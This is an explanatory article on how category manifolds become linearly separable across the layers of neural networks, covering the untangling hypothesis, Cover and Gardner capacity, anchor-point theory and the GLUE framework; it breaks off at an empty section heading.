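# How category manifolds become separable across the layers of vision, speech and language networks

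## What does it mean for categories to be tangled or untangled?

Untangling is a change in how a neural network represents its inputs that makes categories easier to separate. In the early stages of a network that recognizes animals, pictures of dogs and cats produce patterns of activity that are too interleaved for a simple rule to tell apart. In the late stages, a flat boundary can divide them. Neuroscientists introduced the idea to explain how the brain recognizes objects, and researchers have since looked for the same change in artificial networks that process images, speech and text.

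### Layers, representations and readouts

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers. The input is a list of numbers, such as the 14,400 brightness values of a gray photograph of 120 by 120 pixels. Each layer computes a new list from the one before it, and the last layer's list is the answer, often one score for each possible label. The numbers in a layer's list are called the activations of its units. To get one activation, a typical layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and puts the total through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the answers on a large set of examples are mostly right.

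A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filters at every position. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time, combining each new item with its earlier activations. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all the items of a sequence in parallel and mixes them by attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the items.

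A layer's representation of an input consists of all the activations it produces for that input. A layer with 500 units produces 500 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. Every picture of a dog gives one such point, and the cloud of all these points is the category manifold for "dog" at that layer. Many papers call it an "object manifold" instead. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up, like the surface of a globe. Researchers still use the term for clouds of neural data, although Chung and Abbott (2021) point out in *Neural population geometry* that these often don't meet the mathematical definition because of noise and sparse sampling.

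A readout turns a representation into an answer. The linear kind does so with one weighted sum:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_N r_N + b

Here r₁ to r_N are the layer's activations, and w and b are the readout's weights and constant. A positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "not dog". The points that score zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. Two category manifolds are linearly separable if some choice of w and b gives every point of one a positive score and every point of the other a negative score.

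### The untangling hypothesis

In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) tried to explain how monkeys and people recognize a face in a fraction of a second, even though its image on the retina keeps changing with position, distance, angle and lighting. About a million nerve cells carry the image out of the eye, so each image is a point in a space of about a million dimensions, one for each cell. As a face turns and moves, its point travels over a curved surface, and a second face traces out another. DiCarlo and Cox compared the two surfaces to sheets of paper crumpled together, which do not touch but have no flat boundary that fits between them. They hypothesized that the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain areas from the primary visual cortex (V1) to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), flattens these surfaces step by step until a linear readout can tell the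 two faces apart.

They insisted on a linear readout because a single neuron can compute one by adding up its weighted inputs and firing when the sum exceeds a threshold.

DiCarlo and Cox's best evidence came from recordings of about 200 neurons in monkey IT. Linear classifiers could identify an object's category from these neurons despite changes in its position and size, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did little better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large population of simulated V1 neurons. The paper's pictures of Joe's and Sam's manifolds separating are weaker support. DiCarlo and Cox made the IT picture from 500 simulated neurons, which they had built to have the kind of tolerance that recordings suggest. They admitted that they did not know how to compute such responses from real images.

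Researchers extended the hypothesis to trained image networks largely because these networks compute responses from real images. By the time Cohen, Chung and colleagues measured separability layer by layer in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (2020), convolutional networks recognized objects almost as accurately as people, and their representations resembled the brain's. The hypothesis also fits the networks' structure, as Chung explains in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021). A network for object recognition ends in a linear classifier, so its last representation must be close to linearly separable for the network to classify objects correctly. Experimenters can also record every unit of an artificial network, at every layer, for any number of inputs. Cohen and colleagues could therefore replace the yes-or-no question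 of whether categories are separable with a quantity, manifold capacity, which is the number of category manifolds a layer can keep separable per unit.

The analogy between image networks and the brain has limits, since the two may reach a similar result in different ways. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) compared a trained image network with recordings from primates in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*. In both, new categories became easier to learn from a few examples at each successive stage. But the number of directions in which an object manifold varies grew sharply in the network's early layers and shrank in its last ones, while in the primates it stayed low throughout the later visual areas.

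### Two rings in a plane

A small example shows what a layer has to do. Suppose two categories are rings in the plane centered on the origin, an inner one of radius 1 and an outer one of radius 2. Each point is represented by its coordinates (x, y).

No straight line separates the two rings. Suppose some readout ax + by + c were negative everywhere on the inner ring and positive everywhere on the outer one. At the inner points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the scores are a + c and −a + c, which add up to 2c, so 2c must be negative. At the outer points (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the scores are 2a + c and −2a + c. These also add up to 2c, so 2c must be positive too, which is a contradiction. If the two rings hold equally many evenly spread points, the most accurate line touches the inner ring at one point, with all of that ring on one side and a third of the outer ring on the other. It classifies two-thirds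 of the points correctly.

Adding a third coordinate, z = x² + y², to every point puts the inner ring at height 1 and the outer ring at height 4, so the flat plane z = 2.5 separates them. *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling* (Li and Wang, 2023) uses the same coordinate to illustrate the kernel trick, an older machine learning technique that separates data by moving them into a space with more dimensions.

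Standard layers do not square their inputs, but ReLU units can also separate the rings. Suppose a layer has four units that compute ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). Their sum is |x| + |y|. This sum is at most 1.42 on the inner ring and at least 2 on the outer ring, so a linear readout with a threshold of 1.7 classifies every point correctly.

| Point | Ring | x² + y² | Sum of the four ReLU units |
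|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | inner | 1 | 1 |
| (√½, √½) | inner | 1 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0) | outer | 4 | 2 |
| (√2, √2) | outer | 4 | 2.83 |

Without the ReLU step, the layer could not untangle the categories, however many units it had. Each unit would compute an expression of the form px + qy + s. A weighted sum of such expressions has the same form, so a linear readout after the layer would still divide the original plane along a straight line. The same holds for any number of such layers, so untangling needs a nonlinear step.

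Li and Wang seem to be mistaken in attributing the separation more to the added dimensions than to nonlinearity. Adding a third coordinate that is a weighted sum of x and y does not make the rings linearly separable. Their own demonstration uses a procedure they list as nonlinear to make two interlocking crescents separable in four dimensions. Extra dimensions are also not always necessary. Replacing x and y with their absolute values folds the plane along both axes into a single quarter, which turns the rings into two arcs that a straight line can separate.

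### Linked rings and other obstacles

Some layers cannot fold their input, which can limit the categories a network can separate. Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) proves that a network whose layers have only two units cannot separate a disc from a ring around it at any depth, though a third unit makes the problem easy. The layers in the proof use tanh, an S-shaped function that always rises. If such a layer's weights are invertible, it stretches and bends the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc. If they are not invertible, the layer squashes the plane onto a line and mixes the two categories.

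Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, similarly proved that a ReLU network with three units per layer cannot separate two rings linked like those of a chain, whatever its depth. The proof uses the linking number, an integer that counts how often one closed curve winds through another. It is 1 or −1 for the linked rings and zero for curves on opposite sides of a plane, since each could shrink to a point on its own side. An invertible weighted sum can change only the number's sign. ReLU never reverses the order of two values, so all the points can slide gradually to their new positions without one ring crossing the other, which leaves the linking number unchanged. The only other thing a layer can do is flatten space, which makes linked rings intersect. The related *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks* (2025) derives constraints on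 a network's width from linked sets of more general shape.

Several changes to the network can remove this limitation. One extra unit per layer is enough, and so is a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. With a skip connection, a layer can compute x + 2·ReLU(−x), which equals the absolute value of x and therefore folds the number line at zero. Attention can produce an approximate fold, and so can activation functions such as GELU that dip before they rise. When Ren and Lim trained three-unit networks on points from two thickened linked rings, with 30 runs at each depth, the best plain ReLU run reached 92.8 percent accuracy. With skip connections, the best run reached 100 percent at every depth from 3 to 8.

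As the 92.8 percent figure illustrates, a network can classify most points correctly even when it provably cannot separate the two categories. High accuracy from a linear classifier therefore does not prove that the categories are separable.

It is doubtful that such obstacles matter much for real networks, whose layers usually have hundreds or thousands of units. Ren and Lim looked for links among the categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after projecting the images down to three dimensions. Networks with nonmonotonic functions such as GELU outperformed those with monotonic ones by 1.2 percentage points on deer versus dogs, a pair with detected links, and by 0.1 points on frogs versus ships, a pair with few. Ren and Lim describe this evidence as correlational. Links found in the three-dimensional projection also may not exist in the original 3,072 dimensions.

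Beshkov (2025), in *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks*, finds that a ReLU network can change the topology of its data only by gluing points together, which it does by giving different inputs the same representation. Giving two dogs the same representation does no harm to a dog detector, but if a dog and a cat share one, no later layer can separate them. On toy datasets, the topology simplified much more gradually from layer to layer than earlier measurements had suggested.

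### Information that is present and information that is readable

Information theory gives the general rule behind that last point. The mutual information I(C; R) between a category C and a representation R is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about C. A trained network in normal use is deterministic: each layer's representation R₂ is a fixed function of the previous layer's, R₁. The data processing inequality then gives

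I(C; R₂) ≤ I(C; R₁)

so a layer can keep or lose information about the category, and can never add any. A proof in *The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, applies the inequality to a whole stack of layers. Collecting the representations of all the later layers alongside an earlier one yields no more information about the target than the earlier one holds alone.

In the ring example, untangling makes the category easier to read out without adding information about it. If both rings are equally common, identifying the category takes one bit of information, which x and y already contain because they determine which ring a point is on. Yet a linear readout of x and y gets only two-thirds of the points right. Adding x² + y² as an input lets it get all of them right, although the information is still one bit. *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?*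 (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) makes the same point about the visual system, where signals change format but gain no information as they pass through the brain.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied the distinction to artificial networks, illustrating it with a photograph of a lion and the raw code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph. They then trained a separate linear classifier, called a linear probe, on each of a series of layers in ResNet-50, an image network. The probes' error rate fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last layer they tested, although no layer can have gained information about the labels. The size of the drop should be interpreted with caution, because Alain and Bengio kept the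 probes small by pooling each channel of a layer into a single number. This left the probe at the input with only three numbers for a color image, compared with 2,048 for the probe at the last layer tested.

The inequality applies to a complete layer. In a transformer, the representation at one word's position can gain information about that word's category from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from neighboring words, but the earlier layer as a whole already contained that information. The weights don't violate the inequality either. They encode what training extracted from many examples, but they are the same for every input, so they add no information about the current one.

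If a linear probe fails at some layer, the information may be missing or only tangled. DiCarlo and Cox describe how it can be missing when, under heavy occlusion or from an extreme angle, two different objects produce the same image, and no later processing of that image alone can tell them apart. If the information is only tangled, the network may still be able to use it, because the later layers are nonlinear. Alain and Bengio note that training directly pushes only the last layer toward linear separability, and that any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

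A network can also untangle one property without losing the others. DiCarlo and Cox contrast two ways of making Joe and Sam separable. The first collapses each face's manifold to a single point, which discards the angle and position of the head. The second flattens each manifold into a smooth sheet and lines the sheets up, so that one linear readout gives the identity and another gives the pose. Testing whether a plane separates Joe from Sam gives the same result in both cases.

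## How is the separability of category manifolds measured?

A yes-or-no test of linear separability reveals little about a large layer because the answer is nearly always yes. With 4,096 units, a linear readout can divide 2,500 points into any two groups, even groups chosen at random, as long as no point is a weighted sum of the others. Manifold capacity, the number of separable category manifolds per dimension, is more informative. Its theory builds on older results about single points.

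### Coin-toss labels on single points

Take P points in N dimensions and toss a coin to give each one the label +1 or −1. There are 2^P possible outcomes, each of them a dichotomy. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of these dichotomies a hyperplane through the origin can separate:

C(P, N) = 2 × [(P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1)]

The count does not depend on the positions of the points, provided that no point is a weighted sum of fewer than N others. For four points in three dimensions, it is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible dichotomies. The count is the same for four points in a plane separated by any straight line, whether or not it passes through the origin, because a third coordinate that always equals 1 can replace the readout's constant b. If the four points are the corners of a square, a line cannot separate the two dichotomies that group opposite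 corners together.

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the probability that a random dichotomy is separable. This probability is 1 as long as there are no more points than dimensions, and exactly one half when there are twice as many. The drop between the two becomes steeper as the number of dimensions grows:

| Points per dimension (P/N) | Separable when N = 10 | Separable when N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
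| 1.6 | 85% | 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.5% |

With thousands of dimensions, almost every random dichotomy is separable until the number of points exceeds two per dimension, after which almost none is. The capacity for single points is therefore 2.

In 1988 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner extended the result to readouts that keep every point at least a certain distance, the margin, away from the boundary. Gardner's formula for the capacity α₀ at margin κ is

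1/α₀(κ) = ⟨[κ − z]₊²⟩

Here z is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, ⟨ ⟩ is the average over z, and [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The margin κ is measured in units of the typical score that the readout gives an unrelated random point. At κ = 0 the average is ½, which gives Cover's capacity of 2. At κ = 1 the capacity falls to 0.52.

Gardner's own derivation is long, but Clark and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems*, reach the formula in a few lines. Suppose that all points have length 1 and that the readout must give each one a score of at least 1 on its correct side. The weights with the widest margin are then a sum over the points,

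w = λ₁y₁x₁ + λ₂y₂x₂ + … + λ_P y_P x_P

where x is a point, y its label and λ a number that is never negative. Only points that lie exactly on the margin have a positive λ. The score of any one point, multiplied by its label, has two parts. The point's own term contributes λ, and all the other terms together contribute a sum η of many small random numbers, which follows a bell curve. Since λ + η must be at least 1, and λ is zero unless the point lies on the margin, λ = [1 − η]₊. Random points in many dimensions are almost perpendicular to each other, so the squared length of w is about the sum of all the λ². The margin fixes that length, and solving for N/P gives Gardner's formula.

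This shortcut treats the λ's as independent of the points, which is false because they come from fitting those same points. It also leads to a contradiction, since an exact calculation of the length of w involves the average of λ where the shortcut has the average of λ². Clark and Sompolinsky resolved the contradiction with the cavity method, which adds one new point or one new dimension and tracks how everything else responds. They showed that, because of a symmetry in the problem, the shortcut still gives the correct capacity for both points and manifolds.

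### From points to manifolds

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, replaced each point with a manifold. All the points of a manifold share one label, and the readout has to put every one of them on the correct side. Manifold capacity, α, is the largest ratio P/N at which a random dichotomy of P manifolds in N dimensions is separable with high probability, when P and N are both large. Its reciprocal, 1/α, is the number of dimensions a layer needs for each manifold, which is often easier to think about.

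If all the points of a manifold lie on one side of a hyperplane, so do all their weighted averages. Separating manifolds with a hyperplane is therefore the same as separating their convex hulls, the regions these averages fill. A ring is as hard to classify as the disc inside it, and a manifold's holes and concavities do not affect its capacity.

In the extreme case where a layer gave every picture of a dog the same representation, and did the same within every other category, each manifold would be a single point and the capacity would be 2.

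Next, suppose that each category consists of M random points that share only their label. Reversing the sign of a random point leaves it just as random, so all dichotomies of these points are equally likely to be separable, including those that give every point in a category the same label. The total number of points, M × P, can therefore reach 2N, so the capacity P/N is 2/M.

At the other extreme, a manifold may be flat and extend without limit in D directions. A readout gives such a manifold scores of both signs unless its weights are perpendicular to all D directions. For P manifolds, the weights must be perpendicular to PD directions, which leaves N − PD dimensions. Each manifold shrinks to a point in these remaining dimensions, so P can be at most 2(N − PD), and the capacity P/N is 1/(D + ½).

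| Each category manifold is | Capacity | Separable manifolds in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| a single point | 2 | 8,192 |
| 50 unstructured points | 2/50 = 0.04 | 164 |
| unbounded in 20 directions | 1/20.5 = 0.049 | 200 |
| unbounded in 40 directions | 1/40.5 = 0.025 | 101 |

Halving the number of directions in which each manifold varies, from 40 to 20, raises the number of separable manifolds from about 101 to about 200. Chung and colleagues proved that 1/α lies between ½ and D + ½ for a manifold of finite size that varies in D directions. Many manifolds can therefore be separable in one layer even though each contains infinitely many points.

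For manifolds of M points each, 2/M is the capacity to expect from structureless data. Cohen and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, which would be 0.04 with 50 samples per category, but some structured manifolds have a lower capacity. For example, if each category consists of two points on opposite sides of a center very close to the origin, the categories behave almost like unbounded lines, whose capacity is 2/3, while 2/M is 1.

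### Measuring capacity by simulation

Researchers rarely have enough categories to fill a layer to capacity, which could take hundreds or thousands. Since capacity is a ratio, they can reduce the number of dimensions instead. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues starts with samples from P categories, recorded from N units of a layer (they drew 4,096 units at random from each layer), and goes as follows:

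1. Choose a number n smaller than N and project all the samples onto n random directions.
2. Toss a coin for each category to decide its label.
3. Run an optimization program that either finds a hyperplane with every sample on its correct side or establishes that there is none.
4. Repeat with new labels, and record the fraction of dichotomies that are separable.
5. If the fraction is above 50 percent, try a smaller n, and otherwise a larger one. Keep halving the interval until it closes in on the value n_c at which the fraction crosses 50 percent.

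The capacity is P/n_c. With 50 categories of 50 samples each, the search on structureless data would end near n = 1,250, half the number of samples, giving a capacity of 0.04. If the search ended at 400 instead, the capacity would be 0.125. The smallest capacity the procedure can return for 50 categories in 4,096 dimensions is 50/4,096, or 0.012, because the manifolds must be separable in the full set of units. Using random subsets of units instead of random directions gives similar results, except in layers where very few units are active at a time.

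*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) defines simulated capacity without a 50 percent threshold. It divides the number of manifolds, P, by the sum of p_n over n from 1 to N, where p_n is the probability that a random dichotomy is separable after projection to n dimensions. This looks like a misprint, because capacity would then fall as the manifolds became easier to separate. The sum should presumably run over 1 − p_n, the probability of failure. For single points, Cover's formula makes that sum exactly (P − 1)/2, which gives a capacity close to the expected value of 2.

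Either way, the simulation is slow because every step requires many optimizations over all the samples. It also doesn't show why one layer has a higher capacity than another.

### Calculating capacity from anchor points

The theory of Chung and colleagues provides a faster estimate and an explanation. It builds on the derivation for single points, in which w is a sum of points. With manifolds, the sum still has at most one term for each manifold, however many points the manifold contains. The point that represents a manifold in this sum is called its anchor point. It lies on the manifold or within its convex hull, and if each manifold shrank to its anchor point, the best hyperplane would not change. A manifold's anchor point depends on the labels and on the positions of the other manifolds, because these determine which side of the manifold faces the hyperplane.

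The mean-field calculation looks at one manifold and replaces all the others with random numbers. This is the same step as putting η in place of the other points' contributions. Measure all distances in units of the distance from the origin to the manifold's center, and describe each point of the manifold by its offset from the center along D directions. At zero margin, the capacity is then

1/α = ⟨[t₀ + t·s]₊² / (1 + ‖s‖²)⟩

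The symbols have the following meanings:

- t₀ is a random number from the standard bell curve. It is the push that the rest of the manifolds give this manifold's center toward the wrong side of the hyperplane.
- t is a list of D more such numbers, the pushes along each direction in which the manifold varies.
- s is the anchor point, as a list of D offsets from the center. It depends on t₀ and t.
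- t·s is the sum t₁s₁ + … + t_D s_D, and ‖s‖² is the squared length of s.
- ⟨ ⟩ is the average over all draws of t₀ and t.

Chung and colleagues write t₀ and t with minus signs, which changes nothing because the bell curve is symmetric.

The sum t₀ + t·s is how far the anchor point would be on the wrong side if the manifold contributed nothing to w. If every point of the manifold is already on the right side, the draw adds zero to the average. Otherwise w has to change, and the fraction is the squared size of the smallest change that brings the whole manifold to the right side. The average over all draws is the number of dimensions a manifold uses up.

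For a single point, s is always zero, and the average of [t₀]₊² is ½, so the capacity is 2. The same rule covers an unbounded manifold, which is acceptable only if the pushes along all D directions vanish. Cancelling them adds t₁² + … + t_D², which averages D, and the center adds ½ as before.

An example in which each manifold is a line segment shows how the anchor point moves. Each segment extends a distance of 1 to either side of its center, at right angles to the line from the origin to that center.

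| t₀ | t | Anchor point s | Contribution to 1/α | Position of the segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1 (an end) | 0 | entirely on the right side |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (an end) | 0.5 | touches the hyperplane with one end |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 (inside) | 4.25 | lies within the hyperplane |

In the last row, the push against the center is so strong that the whole segment lies in the hyperplane in the best solution, and the anchor point moves inside the segment. Manifolds with flat faces or straight edges can also touch the hyperplane along a whole face or edge.

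For segments that extend a distance R to either side, the average has an exact value:

1/α = ½ + (2/π) × arctan R

This follows from dividing the plane of (t, t₀) pairs into wedges. Draws that lay the segment flat fill a fraction (arctan R)/π of the plane and contribute 2 on average. Draws in which one end touches fill half the plane and contribute 1 on average, and the rest contribute nothing. As the segment grows, capacity falls from 2 at R = 0 to 1 at R = 1 and 0.77 at R = 3, and it approaches 2/3 as the segment becomes infinitely long. At R = 1 the two ends are at right angles as seen from the origin, so they act like two unstructured points and capacity matches 2/M. Longer segments have a capacity below 2/M.

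Manifolds from real networks have no such formula, so researchers draw t₀ and t repeatedly, use a program to find the anchor point for each draw, and average the results. According to Chung and colleagues, relatively few draws are enough. When manifolds differ in shape, the calculation averages their values of 1/α, the number of dimensions needed per manifold. For example, two equally common kinds of manifold with capacities of 0.2 and 0.05 need 5 and 20 dimensions each, or 12.5 on average, so their joint capacity is 0.08. A few categories with widely spread manifolds can therefore lower the capacity of a whole layer.

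The calculation is exact only when P and N are very large, the labels are random, and the centers and directions of variation of different manifolds are unrelated. The last condition is false for trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues found that the calculation agreed well with simulations on image networks once they corrected for related centers.

### Radius and dimension

Anchor points also lead to a description of a manifold's shape that leaves out whatever is irrelevant to classification. Chung and colleagues define the manifold radius R and the manifold dimension D_M as

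R² = ⟨‖s‖²⟩ and D_M = ⟨(t·ŝ)²⟩

where ŝ is the anchor point's offset scaled to length 1. The radius is the typical distance of the anchor points from the center, relative to the center's distance from the origin. The dimension depends on how freely the anchor point can follow the push t. On a small ball the anchor point can move to wherever the push points, so t·ŝ is the full length of t, and its square averages D. On a long, thin manifold the anchor point stays near one of the two tips. It then picks up only one of the D pushes, and the dimension is close to 1.

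When D_M is larger than about 5, these two numbers are enough to predict the capacity, which is close to that of a ball with the same radius and dimension. The manifold acts like a single point that needs a margin of R√D_M:

α ≈ α₀(R√D_M / √(1 + R²))

If R√D_M is large, this simplifies to α ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D_M. A few values of the fuller formula show how the two measures trade off:

| Radius | Dimension | Capacity | Separable manifolds in 4,096 dimensions |
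|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.048 | 195 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.091 | 372 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.11 | 455 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.52 | 2,140 |

Lowering a large manifold's dimension raises capacity almost in proportion, whatever its radius. Lowering the radius R hardly helps until it reaches about 1, because capacity depends on the radius through 1/R², which is tiny when R is large. Below 1, lowering it further helps a great deal. A manifold with 100 dimensions can still be easy to classify if its radius is around 1/√100.

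The manifold dimension can be far smaller than the number of directions in which a manifold varies at all. Chung and colleagues consider an ellipsoid with 200 axes, ten of which are ten times as long as the rest. While the ellipsoid is small, its manifold dimension is about 14. As it grows relative to its distance from the origin, the short axes matter more, and the dimension rises toward 200. The same shape can have different dimensions in different places, so neither measure depends on shape alone. Manifold dimension also differs from intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, which does not depend on labels or the position of the origin.

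Structureless data also have a characteristic radius and dimension. For M random points per category, Cohen and colleagues derive a radius of √(π − 1), about 1.46, and a dimension of about 0.73M. Putting both into the simplified formula gives exactly 2/M. A dimension of 37 would therefore be a strong sign of structure with 1,000 samples per category, where random points would give about 730, but not with 50 samples, where random points would also give about 37.

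### Shared structure among the centers

In a real layer, the centers of different category manifolds tend to point in similar directions. ReLU units cause some of this because their activations are never negative. Cohen and colleagues measure this similarity with the center correlation, which is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between two centers, averaged over all pairs of categories. It is 0 if all centers are perpendicular to each other and 1 if they all lie along one line.

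A component that all centers share does not help tell categories apart, and it makes the manifolds look more compact than they are. Suppose every center is the sum of a shared part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. Each center is then √10, or about 3.2, from the origin, so a manifold whose anchor points are typically 1 away from its center has a radius of about 0.32. But only the individual part helps separate manifolds with random labels, and the radius is 1 relative to that part.

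Cohen and colleagues therefore remove the shared structure first. They search for a small set of directions whose removal leaves the centers nearly uncorrelated. They then project all the samples, not just the centers, onto the remaining dimensions and apply the theory there. The radii and dimensions they report describe these projected manifolds. The method works if the number of removed directions is much smaller than the number of categories.

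Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung (2022), in *Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability*, built the correlations into the theory instead. In their formula, the size of a change in w is no longer an ordinary distance. It stretches along the directions that the correlations pick out. They solved the case of spheres exactly. Let r be the radius of the spheres, r₀ the distance of their centers from the origin, ψ the correlation between centers and λ the correlation between their axes, which are the directions in which the manifolds vary. (This λ has nothing to do with the weights of the points in w.) For spheres with a given number of axes, the capacity at zero margin depends only on

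r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ))

A center correlation of 0.75 thus lowers capacity as much as moving all the spheres to half their distance from the origin, while an axis correlation of 0.75 raises it as much as halving their radii. Shared axes help because they leave the readout fewer directions to ignore. If a change in lighting shifts every category in the same direction, the readout has to ignore only that direction, rather than a separate one for each category. When the axes coincide completely, spheres with any number of axes are as easy to separate as points.

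Wakhloo and colleagues also compared the estimates on a ResNet-50 trained without labels using SimCLR. In the later layers, the older correction, which removes shared directions, gave capacities well above the simulated ones, while the new formula stayed close to them. When the correlations are strong, increases in capacity measured with the older correction may therefore be partly an artifact, and a simulation is the safest check.

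### The GLUE framework

Even the formula for correlated manifolds assumes that the correlations follow a bell-curve model and that the labels are random. Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) dropped both assumptions in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*. Their framework, GLUE, works directly with the given manifolds in their actual positions. On recordings from animal and human brains, the capacities calculated with GLUE matched simulation much more closely than those from earlier theories.

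The central formula, as *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* states it for random labels, is again an average over random draws:

1/α = (1/P) × ⟨max ‖projection of t onto the cone of y₁s₁, …, y_P s_P‖²⟩

This time t is a random list of N numbers, one for each dimension of the layer, and s₁ to s_P are points chosen from each of the P manifolds. The cone contains every sum of the labeled points with weights that are zero or positive, which are exactly the sums that could make up w. The projection is the vector in the cone closest to t, and the anchor points are the chosen points that make the projection longest. The calculation uses all the manifolds together, so it accounts for any relation between their centers or axes without a separate correction. The difference between the result and the simulated capacity shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

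GLUE can also measure capacity for a single task. With only two categories, the capacity is 2/N*, where N* is the smallest number of dimensions in which the two are still separable. Researchers have used this version to study reasoning models.

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, call this number of dimensions the critical dimension and express it through three measures:

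N_crit = P × D_eff / (Ψ_eff × (1 + 1/R_eff²))

The effective dimension D_eff and effective radius R_eff correspond to the manifold dimension and radius, but are computed from the new calculation's anchor points. The effective utility Ψ_eff is a new quantity between 0 and 1 that falls when a layer compresses its manifolds more than separation requires. Since capacity is P/N_crit, the formula is the older approximation (1 + 1/R²)/D multiplied by Ψ_eff.

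The utility must be small for very compact manifolds, or the formula would give impossibly high capacities. With a radius of 0.01 and a dimension of 10, the older approximation yields a capacity of 1,000, but even single points have a capacity of only 2, so the utility must be 0.002 or less. The utility falls as manifolds shrink because shrinking an already tiny manifold adds almost no capacity.

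GLUE also measures how the manifolds lie relative to each other. Center alignment is the counterpart of center correlation, and axis alignment measures how much different manifolds vary in the same directions. Center-axis alignment compares the centers of some manifolds with the axes of others. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tested the measures on pairs of synthetic manifolds with 200 points each in 1,000 dimensions. Each measure tracked the true value of the property it represents, and increasing the dimension, radius, center alignment or axis alignment made the manifolds harder to separate.

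The result for axis alignment conflicts with the other work. Wakhloo and colleagues found that spheres are easier to separate when they share axes, and Chou, Kim and colleagues list stronger axis alignment among the ways to raise capacity. The spheres were numerous and randomly labeled, whereas the synthetic check used two manifolds at a time, which may explain the difference. Until this is resolved, a change in axis alignment alone is not evidence of tangling or untangling.

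### How capacity differs from probe accuracy

A researcher trains a linear probe on one particular set of labels, such as dog versus cat, and reports its accuracy on held-out samples. Capacity requires every sample to be on its correct side, and it involves no held-out samples or accuracy score. The standard version assigns the two labels at random with equal probability.

Because of these differences, either probe accuracy or capacity can change while the other stays the same. A probe may reach 100 percent accuracy in two layers, even though the categories in one remain separable after projection to 300 dimensions and those in the other need 1,000, so only capacity distinguishes the layers. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues describe GLUE as an average-case counterpart of the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the hyperplane with the widest margin. The support vector machine can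 use the best direction in the entire layer, whereas capacity depends on how well the categories remain separable when projected into random lower-dimensional spaces.

Capacity also follows from the manifolds' radius, dimension and correlations, so a researcher can trace an increase to its geometric cause, which is not possible with a probe's accuracy alone. The probe's advantage is that it tests whether a boundary also works for new samples. Cohen and colleagues expected boundaries between manifolds with a small radius and dimension to work well for new samples too, but they did not test this.

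The choice of labels matters most when categories form groups. Suppose the manifolds of all animals lie close together and far from those of all vehicles. A probe can then separate animals from vehicles perfectly, but most random dichotomies put some animals with some vehicles and separate them from the other animals, which the grouping makes harder. Cohen and colleagues point out that such clusters can help a specific classification while lowering capacity. With 50 categories there are 2^50 dichotomies, about a quadrillion, and almost none of them are relevant to a network's task, so a layer could become better at that task while its capacity fell.

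Labels assigned by coin toss are also +1 for about half of the categories, whereas recognition usually means picking out one category from many. Chung and colleagues calculated capacity when only a small fraction f of the labels is +1. For single points, it grows roughly as 1/(f × |ln f|), or about 13 for one category in 50. Manifolds show this gain only if f times the square of their radius is much smaller than 1. The capacity for large manifolds stays near 1/D however rare the +1 label is. For small manifolds, the standard capacity therefore understates how many categories a layer could pick out one at a time.

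Capacity also depends on the number of samples. Adding samples can only enlarge a manifold's convex hull, so it can lower capacity but never raise it. A capacity of 0.08 is twice the structureless value of 2/M if M, the number of samples per category, is 50, and 20 times that value if M is 500. Comparisons between layers are fair when every layer processes the same samples. To compare studies, Cohen and colleagues divide the capacity by 2/M, or they shuffle the samples among the categories and measure again. When they created manifolds by shifting or distorting a single picture, they could add samples until the capacity stopped changing. With photographs of different dogs, the samples run out before the capacity stops changing.

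Finally, capacity does not allow for errors. If one photograph of a cat is mislabeled "dog", the convex hull of the dog manifold stretches to include a point among the cats. A probe may misclassify that photograph and lose a fraction of a percent in accuracy. But to count as separable under capacity, every dichotomy that puts dogs and cats on opposite sides needs a hyperplane that accommodates the stray point. If the point lies within the convex hull of the cat manifold, no such hyperplane exists. Noise in the activations causes the same problem because it blurs the edges of every manifold. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by studying networks that always respond identically to the same input, and noted that the theory could be extended to manifolds that are never perfectly separable.

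## What happens to object categories in image networks?

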